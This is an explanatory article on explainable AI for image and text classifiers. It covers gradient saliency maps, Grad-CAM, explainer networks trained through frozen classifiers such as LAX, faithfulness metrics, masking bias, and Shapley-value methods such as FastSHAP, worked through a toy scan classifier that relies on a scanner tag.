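# Explanation methods trained with a classifier's own gradients, and whether they describe the original model

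## What it means to train an explainer with a classifier's gradients

Explainable artificial intelligence is a branch of machine learning that studies why models produce the outputs they do. Much of it deals with classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph or a medical scan and return a probability for each of several categories. Most image and text classifiers are now neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision just by looking at them. Some researchers therefore train a second network, called an explainer, to explain the classifier's decisions. Correct explanations to train on are rarely available, so the explainer learns from the classifier's gradients, which measure how a network's output would change if a value it depends on, such as an input or a weight, changed slightly.

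A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the idea. Suppose it estimates the probability of disease from a scan, where x1 is the strength of a lesion and x2 the strength of a small tag that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of its images. Each is normally 0 (absent) or 1 (present). The classifier, f0, computes

p = sigmoid(x1 + 3·x2 − 2)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number z into a probability. The sum in brackets is the score. Raise x1 a little and the score rises by the same amount; raise x2 a little and it rises three times as far. These rates of change, one for each input, make up the gradient of the score, (1, 3). The tag counts three times as much as the lesion. A scan with a lesion and no tag gets p = 0.27 and a scan with a tag and no lesion gets 0.73, so a doctor who treats anything above one half as positive is in effect reading the tag. Real models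 can go wrong in this way. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a review of 61 studies, list acquisition markers among the cues on which a model may rely while still giving correct answers.

A post-hoc explanation is one produced for a classifier after its training has finished. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) contrast this approach with models whose architecture is supposed to also serve as the explanation, such as decision trees. They note that the post-hoc tool is usually an algorithm, such as one that computes the gradient, but can also be an auxiliary model. An explainer is an auxiliary model of this kind. Its output is often a heatmap, which gives each part of the input, such as a pixel or word, a score meant to measure how much it mattered to the decision.

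Researchers can use gradients in explanation methods in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can display the classifier's gradient as the explanation, use it to train an explainer, or use the gradient of an explanation loss to retrain the classifier.

### Displaying the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear score like the one above, where the size of each weight gives the importance of the matching pixel. A deep network's score is not linear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the class score at that image. Their saliency map shows the absolute size of each entry in the gradient (for colour images, the largest of the three channels). Computing the map takes one backward pass and does not change the network's weights. They also used the maps to locate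 objects, with a network trained only on category labels, and reached a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9 per cent for the fully supervised winner. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is, but this does not show whether the classifier used the object.

Pixel-level maps tend to look almost the same whichever category one asks about, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM*. Their method moves the calculation to the network's last convolutional layer, which consists of a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first takes the gradient of the class score, before the network turns scores into probabilities, with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages those gradients over each map k to get one weight per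 map, and then adds the maps up in proportion to their weights:

α_k = average over cells (i, j) of ∂y/∂A^k_ij

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A^k)

Here y is the class score, A^k is the k-th feature map, and ReLU sets negative values to zero because the method is meant to show only regions that count in favour of the class. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the older networks the team used, and software stretches it to cover the image. Grad-CAM has become a default in applied work. Al-Hammad and colleagues counted 76 uses of explanation methods, and 36 of them were Grad-CAM.

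One of Grad-CAM's selling points was that it needs no retraining. Its predecessor, Class Activation Mapping, works only on networks with a particular arrangement of final layers, so other networks must be rebuilt and retrained first. In a comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the rebuilt network misclassified 33.4 per cent of images and the original 30.4 per cent. The rebuilt network's heatmaps explain a slightly less accurate classifier, not the original.

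Even when the classifier has not been changed, its gradient supports only a narrow claim. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes gradient explanations as having a clear meaning, which is how small changes to the input locally affect the output, or sensitivity. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) therefore separates saliency from attribution methods, and likens it to the adjoint models that weather forecasters use to trace a forecast back to its initial conditions. For f0, the gradient of the score on a scan with a lesion and no tag is still (1, 3), so a saliency map ranks the absent tag first. This is correct as a statement about sensitivity, since adding a tag would move the score more than strengthening the lesion, but it is a poor account of where this scan's score came from. Multiplying each gradient by its input, a common variant, gives (1, 0) and attributes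 the score to the lesion.

Saturation is another problem when the gradient is taken of the probability rather than the score. That gradient is p(1 − p) times (1, 3). For a scan with a lesion and an unusually bright tag, x2 = 3, p is 0.9997, the sigmoid is almost flat, and the gradient for the tag is about 0.001. Yet erasing the tag lowers p to 0.27. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still receive a gradient near zero wherever the function is locally flat. In f0, the gradients keep their three-to-one ratio because both inputs pass through the same sigmoid, but in a deep network features can saturate separately, so the gradients can also rank them wrongly.

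Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which discards where in the map the score was sensitive. Sarpong and Commey cite a later variant, HiResCAM, that drops this step because averaging can produce maps that misrepresent the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that no map of this sort shows how the network represents the pixels and uses them from layer to layer. An explanation that matches the gradient perfectly therefore matches only the classifier's local sensitivity.

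### Training an explainer through a frozen classifier

The second kind of method uses the gradient to train an explainer, and nobody looks at the gradient itself. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) trains a network that takes an image and a category and outputs a mask, a heatmap with values between 0 and 1. Applying the mask hides or replaces parts of the image, giving a masked input. The classifier scores the masked input, a loss function turns that score into a penalty, and training adjusts the masking network to reduce the penalty. The trained network needs only one pass per image, so it is much faster than searching for a good mask for each image, which normally took more than a hundred steps.

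The classifier in such a set-up is frozen: its weights stay fixed while gradients pass through them on the way to the explainer. If θ stands for the explainer's weights, m for the mask and x̃ for the masked input, the chain rule of calculus gives

dL/dθ = dL/dp · dp/dx̃ · dx̃/dm · dm/dθ

The factor dp/dx̃ is the classifier's own gradient, which a saliency map also displays, but taken at the masked input instead of the original. For f0, suppose a scan has both lesion and tag, the mask half-hides each, and the loss is −log p, which falls as the probability of disease rises. The masked score is 0.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 0, so p is one half. The derivative of the loss is −0.5 for the lesion's mask value and −1.5 for the tag's, so training pushes the mask open three times as strongly over the tag as over the lesion. The classifier's parameters 1, 3 and −2 stay fixed, and the gradient passes its dependence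 on the tag to the explainer.

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, use a frozen image classifier's gradients to train a small module attached to it, so nobody has to draw the correct heatmaps by hand. But those gradients also depend on the loss that researchers chose. Dabkowski and Gal's loss has four terms. Two depend on the classifier, which should still recognise the object from what the mask keeps and fail to recognise it from the rest. The other two reward smooth, small masks and would be the same for any classifier. If the finished heatmap is a neat, compact blob, some of that neatness comes from those two terms.

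### Retraining the classifier

Training can also use gradients to update the classifier's own weights. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) does this by adding terms to the training loss that reward a classifier whose explanations do well on insertion and deletion, two standard scores for heatmaps. Madsen and colleagues treat optimising a model until its explanations become faithful as one of three emerging directions for the field, but they warn against taking that faithfulness for granted.

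The approach is reasonable when people will use the retrained classifier (f1), but the resulting explanations may not describe the original classifier (f0). For example, a loss that rewards heatmaps centred on lesions can shrink the classifier's weight on the tag. The heatmap is then right about f1 and wrong about f0.

Training can change a classifier's heatmaps even when explanation isn't the goal. Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand small malicious changes to its input, makes gradient maps sparser and visually cleaner. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces this to an implicit penalty on the size of the gradient, which training on ordinary images lacks. Because adversarial training produces a different function, the cleaner maps give no reason to think that the ordinary classifier relied on the same outlines.

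### Faithfulness, plausibility and four scores

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that anyone who judges explanations must distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two terms they took from earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Because f0 relies on the tag, a heatmap that highlights the lesion is plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights the tag will look broken to a radiologist.

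Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the punctuation and make better decisions, even though every heatmap would be unfaithful to the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make the same point about images in *RISE*. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a test that compares heatmaps with boxes drawn around cars will penalise a heatmap that correctly shows the road. Applied fields have been slow to adopt this view. Of the 61 dental studies, 56 checked in some way whether the highlighted region made anatomical sense, and none tested faithfulness.

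Researchers disagree about how far a single heatmap can be right. Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two conflicting heatmaps is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance differently. The gradient and gradient-times-input maps of f0 support their view. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep the notion of faithfulness but treat it as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They also observe that heatmaps assume the parts of an input contribute independently, which is true of the score of f0 but of few real networks. Heatmaps can be tested under either position, because changing the parts a heatmap marks should still change the output.

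Four scores measure how well that prediction holds. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced insertion and deletion for images. Insertion adds pixels back to a blank or blurred image, most important first, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability, so higher is better. Deletion removes pixels from the full image in the same order and measures the area under the same kind of curve, so lower is better. DeYoung and colleagues used comprehensiveness and sufficiency in a benchmark of seven text datasets. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted words are removed, so larger is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, so smaller is better.

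For a scan with both lesion and tag, with "removed" meaning set to 0, f0 gives these results:

| Heatmap ranks first | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Lesion | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

All four measures correctly favour the heatmap that a doctor would reject. But they can be gamed, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports large gains in comprehensiveness and sufficiency with no change in the model's accuracy on its task.

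Each of these numbers also comes from running a particular model on altered inputs. For a plain gradient map, that model can only be f0. For a trained explainer, it could also be a tuned f1 or a substitute that learned to handle masked inputs, and the score may already have served as the training loss. A high score therefore doesn't settle which model, or which objective, a trained explanation describes.

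## Training a heatmap explainer through a frozen classifier

When the classifier stays frozen, the explainer trains against the original model, f0, rather than a tuned copy. It is still unclear how much of the finished heatmap comes from f0 and how much from the loss.

### One training step

The explainer turns an image x into a mask m, and the mask blends the image with a filler a, which may be plain black, a random colour or a blurred copy of the image. For each pixel i:

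x̃_i = m_i · x_i + (1 − m_i) · a_i

The frozen classifier turns the masked input x̃ into a probability p for the target class. The loss L has a part C that depends on p and a part R that depends only on the mask, for instance on its size. With these details included, the chain rule for the explainer's weights θ becomes:

dL/dθ = Σ_i [ dC/dp · ∂p/∂x̃_i · (x_i − a_i) + ∂R/∂m_i ] · ∂m_i/∂θ

The classifier's own gradient enters only through ∂p/∂x̃_i. The factor (x_i − a_i) is the difference between the pixel and its filler value. If both are black, this factor is zero, and the explainer receives no gradient from the classifier for that pixel, even if a dark patch there determined the classifier's output.

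Freezing the classifier takes some care because many image networks keep running averages of their activations, which can drift during training even when the weights are fixed.

In the earlier example, where the lesion and tag were half hidden from the two-input classifier f0, the gradient was three times as large for the tag as for the lesion. Suppose each mask value is the sigmoid of one explainer weight that starts at 0. One gradient step of size 1 then raises the mask from 0.50 to 0.53 over the lesion and to 0.59 over the tag, and p rises from 0.50 to 0.58. Without a penalty on mask size, training would keep raising both mask values toward 1, because both inputs add to the score.

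The researcher can then add a penalty of λ times the sum of the two mask values. If λ is below 0.12, the best mask shows both lesion and tag. Between 0.27 and 0.81 it shows only the tag, and above 2.64 it shows nothing. The classifier is the same throughout, so whether the lesion appears in the heatmap depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

### The first masking networks

Dabkowski and Gal built their loss around two definitions. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of an image that alone lets the classifier reach a confident answer. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In their example, a photograph of seals, a patch with part of one whiskered face was enough for more than 90 per cent confidence, while the destroying region had to be much larger to remove the evidence for seals. They wanted one mask that did both jobs, so the loss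 combines them:

L = λ1 · roughness(m) + λ2 · mean(m) − log p(kept part) + λ3 · p(hidden part)^λ4

They also described two ways masking can mislead. The filler that replaces a masked region can add evidence, as when painting a region green suggests grass and raises the probability of a giraffe. A mask can also carry a faint pattern, nearly invisible to people, that disrupts the classifier's prediction without hiding anything important. To make both problems less likely, they penalised rough masks and drew a new filler at every step, using a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise.

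Dabkowski and Gal's masks depended to some extent on the classifier. An explainer trained on AlexNet, an older and weaker network, produced larger regions than those trained on GoogLeNet or ResNet-50. But the explainer for these photographs was built on a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise objects, and they acknowledged that it might have biases of its own.

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, built an explainer that outputs a separate mask for every class in one pass. They trained it from scratch so that it could not use knowledge from a dataset of outlined objects. The loss is low when the classifier recognises the right classes through the mask and is as unsure as possible about the rest of the image. The loss also keeps the area of each mask between a minimum and a maximum. The explainer processed 210 test images in about 8 seconds, whereas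 a method that searches for a mask for each image took almost six hours.

The masks were specific to their class. On photographs containing cats, the classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 73 per cent. This fell to 61 per cent when only the region in the cat mask was visible, and to 6 per cent when only the region in the dog mask was. With Grad-CAM's maps, the figures were 44 and 9 per cent. The mask for a train also covered the tracks, as did the maps from other methods, so the classifier probably relies on the tracks.

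### LAX and the score behind it

Singh and colleagues call their method LAX (Learnable Adapter eXplanation). They designed it together with a score for heatmaps, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), because they thought insertion and deletion misjudge two kinds of heatmap. The first kind covers far more of the image than the classifier needs but still scores well. The second marks a region that is enough for the right answer but scores badly on deletion because another region is also enough.

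MSI splits the heatmap at a threshold into a kept part and the rest, and then compares the classifier's accuracy on different versions of the image:

base score = ½ · [(accuracy on kept part − accuracy on rest) + (average Show − average Hide)]

MSI = base score − share of the image above the threshold

"Average Show" is the accuracy as pixels are added in order of importance, down to the threshold. "Average Hide" starts with only the kept pixels and deletes them in the same order.

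Suppose a diseased scan contains a lesion and a tag, each filling half of the image. For f0, a heatmap that marks only the tag has a base score of 1 and covers half the image, so its MSI is 0.5. A heatmap that marks both also has a base score of 1, but it covers the whole image, so its MSI is 0. Marking only the lesion gives −1. MSI therefore ranks the tag-only heatmap, which is faithful and compact, highest.

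MSI does less well with a classifier that needs only one of two regions and accepts either. A heatmap that marks one region gets a base score of 0.5 and an MSI of 0, and a heatmap that marks both also gets an MSI of 0. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a score near zero can mean an oversized mask or a small, valid one that leaves out other solutions. MSI also depends on the heatmap's values, not just their order. Squaring every value would leave the ranking of pixels unchanged but could shrink the area above the threshold.

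LAX attaches a small convolutional network, the adapter, to the frozen classifier. The adapter doesn't look at the image. It reads the classifier's last stack of feature maps, 512 of them, and reduces them in four layers to a single grid of 8 by 8 cells (7 by 7 for the bird photographs described below). A sigmoid puts each cell between 0 and 1, and software stretches the grid to the size of the image and multiplies the two. The masked image goes through the same frozen classifier a second time, and the loss is

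L = cross-entropy(true label, prediction on masked image) + λ · entropy(softmax(m / t))

Cross-entropy is small when the classifier gives the true label a high probability. The entropy term is meant to concentrate the mask on a few cells. The two terms come from the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping as little of the input as possible while still predicting the output.

The entropy term pulls masks towards a particular size that has nothing to do with the classifier, rather than simply favouring small masks. The softmax turns the mask values into shares that add up to 1, so a fully open mask has the same entropy as a fully closed one. With values between 0 and 1 and the published temperature t = 0.5, entropy is lowest when about a fifth of the cells are fully open and the others fully closed. On the simplest dataset LAX's masks covered 20.5 per cent of the image, though this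 match could be a coincidence.

The loss also has no counterpart to Dabkowski and Gal's last term or to Stalder and colleagues' requirement that the classifier be uncertain about the hidden part. LAX therefore trains an explainer to find enough evidence, but does not require it to find all the evidence.

Singh and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on each of three datasets, then froze it and trained the adapter for 500 passes through the data. Synthetic MNIST contains handwritten digits placed at random among noise and distracting shapes, so the digit is nearly always the only useful region. CUB-200 consists of bird photographs, from which they used 20 species, and CIFAR-10 of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their comparison with Grad-CAM, using pixel values to set the order of insertion and deletion, came out as follows:

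| Dataset | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Base score | Mask size | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic MNIST | LAX | 0.917 | 0.142 | 0.787 | 0.205 | 0.582 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.744 | 0.250 | 0.509 | 0.418 | 0.091 |
| CUB-200 | LAX | 0.767 | 0.415 | 0.445 | 0.265 | 0.180 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.244 | 0.264 | −0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | LAX | 0.739 | 0.581 | 0.345 | 0.337 | 0.007 |
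| | Grad-CAM | 0.637 | 0.384 | 0.374 | 0.599 | −0.225 |

On Synthetic MNIST, LAX is ahead on every measure, and its lead in MSI comes partly from a better base score and partly from smaller masks. On the bird images, the masks are the same size, so the whole lead comes from the base score. On CIFAR-10, LAX wins on insertion but clearly loses on deletion. Its base score there is lower than those of four of the five methods it was compared with, and its lead in MSI comes entirely from smaller masks.

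Singh and colleagues interpret the deletion result as a sign that many CIFAR-10 images contain several regions, each sufficient for the right answer, so deleting one does little harm. They base this on looking through the images, and they show a few examples, each next to its marked region and everything outside that region.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also reports images in which a small patch was enough for the classifier, yet removing it did not lower the classifier's confidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for small regions that each preserved at least 90 per cent of the classifier's original confidence. They report an average of nearly two per image when regions are not allowed to overlap. But their breakdown shows only one such region in 79 to 87 per cent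 of images, which would put the average closer to 1.2. Their search could have missed some regions, since it began from patches that a heatmap already ranked highly. So some images do have several sufficient regions, but on ImageNet such images may be the exception.

CIFAR-10 classifiers also need very few pixels. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only 5 per cent of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 test image, chosen to preserve the classifier's confidence. A ResNet-18 still classified 94.8 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 19.2 per cent for people. Pixels chosen for one network rarely worked for another, even one of the same design: a second ResNet-18 classified only 25.8 per cent correctly. This fits the idea that many different parts of a CIFAR-10 image can be sufficient, so sufficiency is a weak reason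 to choose any particular part as the explanation.

Some of the gap has a simpler explanation. When the test deletes pixels by value, a smaller mask loses fewer pixels at each threshold. Singh and colleagues also ran the test with equal percentages of pixels deleted at each step, and the difference in deletion shrank from 0.197 to 0.084. More than half of LAX's deficit therefore depends on how the test sets the number of pixels to delete. The rest is what one would expect from a loss with no term for the hidden part of the image. Accuracy on the hidden part would help separate these explanations, but it appears only within the combined base score.

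### True label or the classifier's own prediction

LAX's cross-entropy term uses the true label as its target rather than the classifier's prediction. The choice makes no difference for images the classifier gets right, because the two agree. When the classifier gets an image wrong, the true label trains the mask to support the correct class, whereas the prediction would train it to support the class the classifier chose.

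A healthy patient's scan carries the tag, and f0 wrongly gives a 0.73 probability of disease only because of it. If the target is the true label, "healthy", the explainer learns to hide the tag, since that lowers p to 0.12 and makes the masked answer correct. The heatmap then omits the only cause of the mistake. If the target is the classifier's own answer, "disease", the explainer learns to keep the tag visible, and the heatmap shows the doctor that the tag caused the mistake.

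Stalder and colleagues trained the explainer on true labels because, they argued, labels help it with objects that the classifier misses, and using predictions would require a cut-off to decide which classes count as predicted. They also assumed that the classifier performs very well on its training images, and said that predictions might be better for a classifier with many false positives. Training on labels did not always hide errors. In one test image without a bottle, the classifier gave "bottle" a probability above 60 per cent, and the explainer still produced a strong bottle mask. In a few other images, the strongest mask belonged to a class that the classifier had not ranked first. They suggested that the explainer might have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier did, which would be useful in an object detector but is a fault in an explanation of the classifier.

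The choice between training the explainer with true labels and training it with the classifier's predictions matters more when the classifier is less accurate on the training images. If the classifier gets 99 per cent of them right, labels and predictions give almost the same gradients. If it gets 70 per cent right, training with labels makes the explainer account for answers the classifier never gave on 30 per cent of the images.

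More recent work tends to use the predicted class as the target. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer through a frozen vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. By default, the explainer targets the class that the classifier gives the highest probability. Average insertion was 0.611 for the predicted class and 0.566 for the true class. For one image that the classifier wrongly labelled "can opener", the heatmap centred on bottle caps, which plausibly explains the error. Carter and colleagues also selected pixels by the predicted class, explicitly to avoid adding information about the true one.

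Using the classifier's prediction as a hard label still discards its confidence. If f0 gives a class a probability of 0.73 and the target is 1, the loss favours any mask that makes the classifier more certain than it was. Carter and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 networks were on average slightly more confident on the 5 per cent of pixels than on the whole image. Training the mask so that the classifier's probability on the masked image matches the original 0.73 would avoid this.

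### Inputs the classifier has never met

Freezing the classifier keeps it unchanged, but it may still behave abnormally on masked images, which are unlike anything in its training data. Stalder and colleagues noticed that a completely black image got relatively high scores for all classes.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how blacking out parts of ImageNet photographs changes a classifier's predictions. A ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of a flatworm, but with some patches blacked out it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. When a random half of each image was missing, many of its predictions fell into a few unrelated classes such as mazes and crosswords. The team also tested heatmaps from LIME, which scores image regions by switching them on and off. They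 removed the regions each heatmap ranked highest and found that, for the ResNet-50, LIME's heatmaps did no better than random ones.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they can leave out a patch entirely instead of painting over it. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer with patches left out mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. An explainer trained with gradients can't use this method directly, because each patch is either kept or left out, and ordinary gradients can't pass through that choice.

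Researchers disagree about why masked inputs are a problem for explanations. Some say that nobody can tell whether a drop in confidence comes from the missing information or from the unusual appearance of the masked input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed the prediction. They object instead that readers expect a heatmap to reflect what the model learned from data, while its output on inputs unlike its training data depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights. For example, suppose a text model learns to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, which never occurred in training, so every explanation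 relies on an output that the data never determined.

On this argument, a heatmap trained through f0 can accurately show how f0 responds to masked images and still mislead readers about how it handles ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues also found that unfamiliar inputs make good scores easier to get. They retrained text classifiers on examples with most of the words removed at random, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on such inputs. Comprehensiveness scores then fell, by up to 24 points for a simple random search for important words, because it had been easier with the standard models to find words whose removal sent the confidence to an extreme. An explainer trained by gradient descent optimises the same kind of quantity, so it can benefit from the same weakness.

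Schinagl and colleagues try to limit this by keeping masks coarse, warning that training on single pixels would let the explainer exploit fine patterns aimed at weaknesses of the particular classifier. Their method ranks whole regions, on a grid that changes in size and position from step to step. LAX's grid of 8 by 8 cells is also too coarse for such patterns, although Singh and colleagues chose it because it gave better and more stable results. Coarse masks still do not make the masked image look normal. LAX multiplies the image by the heatmap, so its classifier always receives a partly darkened picture.

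Some repairs leave the classifier's weights unchanged. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that correctly answered "tumour" but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. f0 has a similar default, giving a blank scan a disease probability of only 0.12. Their correction replaces the classifier's raw scores z for a masked input with Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected answer matches the classifier's answer on the complete input. For two classes, W and b contain six numbers in total, and the fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. On the brain scans, LIME and another popular method produced heatmaps with better sufficiency scores after the correction.

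Random masking sometimes hides the tumour, but the correction is still fitted to output "tumour". The correction also changes which function the heatmap describes, because the scores now come from f0 and the extra layer together. Fine-tuning a whole copy of the classifier on masked inputs changes that function even more.

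## Fine-tuned copies that answer for partial inputs

A more thorough fix than Sridhar and colleagues' small correction is to fine-tune a full copy of the classifier f0 on inputs with random parts hidden, until the copy's output on the partial input matches f0's output on the complete one. This copy, called a surrogate, then replaces f0 whenever part of the input is missing. f0 keeps its weights and still makes the decisions, but the explanation is now based on the copy's outputs.

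### Training the copy

For each training image x, f0 makes a prediction from the whole image. The copy g makes one from x_S, the same image with only a random set S of its parts visible. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L(β) = average over x and S of KL( f0(x) ‖ g(x_S; β) )

β denotes the copy's weights. The target is f0's full set of probabilities, so training needs no labels and preserves f0's mistakes and uncertainty.

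The loss can't usually reach zero, because different images look the same once enough of them is hidden. If f0 gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on half of the images that share a visible patch and 0.1 on the other half, the best answer for that patch is 0.5. In general, the ideal copy gives the average of f0's predictions over all images that share the visible part:

g(x_S) = E[ f0(x) | x_S ]

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) relies on this result. The average depends on f0 and on which images are common in the data.

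A fine-tuned copy still helps with vision transformers, even though they can skip missing patches. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches in several ways and measured how far the predictions moved from those on the full image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods kept the predictions close. When more were missing, the predictions of classifiers without fine-tuning moved further away, even when the classifiers skipped the patches. Fine-tuned copies stayed closest at every level, whether they skipped the missing patches or received them as zeros. Training the classifier on masked images from the start would also work, but it can't help explain a classifier trained without masking.

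### Shapley values

Once a model can answer for any part of an input, researchers can measure what each part contributes. Many use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the profit of a group of players who cooperate. In an explanation, the players are parts of the input, and the profit v(S) is the model's output for a class when only the parts in S are visible. With d parts, the Shapley value of part i is

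φ_i = (1/d) · Σ over S without i of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] / C(d−1, |S|)

where C(d−1, |S|) counts the sets of the same size that leave out i. In other words, uncover the parts one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when part i appears, and average over all orders. The values add up to the difference between the output with everything visible and the output with nothing visible. Parts that contribute equally get equal credit, and a part that never changes v gets zero.

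Suppose we hide an input from f0 by setting it to 0. For a scan with both a lesion and a tag, the score before the sigmoid is −2 with nothing visible, −1 with only the lesion visible, 1 with only the tag visible and 2 with both visible. Revealing the lesion adds 1 and revealing the tag adds 3, whether each is revealed first or second, so the Shapley values are 1 for the lesion and 3 for the tag.

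The exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of parts. For a vision transformer that divides an image into 196 patches, there are about 10^59 such sets. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, samples some of the sets and fits the values to them, but it must repeat this process for every image. Covert and colleagues found that it needed more than 100,000 model evaluations before its estimates for one transformer prediction stabilized.

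### FastSHAP

Jethani and colleagues train an explainer that outputs all the Shapley values in one pass. Their objective, FastSHAP, uses the same fitting problem as KernelSHAP but solves it for all images at once:

L(θ) = average over x, y and S of [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i in S of φ_i(x, y; θ) ]²

The φ_i must also add up to v(all) − v(∅). Each training step draws an image x, a class y and a random set S of image parts, then runs the copy with only S visible and with nothing visible. The explainer's scores for the parts in S should add up to the difference between these two outputs, and training reduces the squared error in that sum. S is drawn from a fixed distribution that favours very small and very large sets.

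Unlike LAX, FastSHAP draws its masks at random, so the copy only supplies target numbers. No gradient passes through the copy that the explainer could use to find an odd mask that pushes the output to an extreme.

The main advantage of FastSHAP is that the best possible explainer is known in advance. Jethani and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the explainer outputs the exact Shapley values of v. Researchers can therefore run KernelSHAP for a long time on the same copy and measure how far the explainer is from the result. With a masking network, the best heatmap also depended on penalties for size and smoothness, and researchers could not calculate it independently.

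On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 columns, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's explainer, and the best competing method needed at least 200. The image experiments used ResNet-50 networks and a grid of 14 by 14 regions. Explaining 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, took FastSHAP 0.04 minutes and KernelSHAP 586 minutes on the same copy. Training the copy and the explainer took about 146 minutes, against 73 for the copy alone, so FastSHAP takes less total time than KernelSHAP after roughly 125 images.

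Exact Shapley values are out of reach for images, so the team removed or kept the highest-ranked regions and measured how often a separately trained network still agreed with f0's label:

| Method | CIFAR-10, regions removed (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, regions kept (higher is better) | Imagenette, regions removed (lower is better) | Imagenette, regions kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
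| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP on the copy | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

FastSHAP and KernelSHAP estimate the same Shapley values here but score quite differently. At least one of them must be some way off, but the test doesn't show which.

An explainer that is accurate on average can also explain single inputs poorly. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, show a restaurant review that a language model classed as negative. A trained explainer missed the phrase "not amazing", which a much slower calculation picked out. To catch such cases, they train several explainers from different random starts and use extra computation only on inputs where the explainers disagree.

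### ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi

ViT Shapley, the method of Covert and colleagues, applies the same objective to vision transformers. The copy starts from the classifier's own weights. The explainer is another transformer of about the same size, which gives each of the 196 patches a score for every class. The team also proved a bound on the explainer's average error:

average error ≤ √( 2 · H · (L − L*) )

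H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d−1), about 5.9 for d = 196 patches, and L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would have. Lowering the loss therefore brings the explainer closer to them. But L* is usually above zero and nobody can compute it for real images, so the training loss alone isn't enough to determine how large the error is.

ViT Shapley was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 evaluations. On bone and joint X-rays, its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.307, compared with 0.537 for a plain gradient map and 0.847 for a random order. On Imagenette it had the best insertion score, 0.985, although a random order already got 0.951. These tests used the fine-tuned copy's probabilities, so they measure how well the explainer describes the copy.

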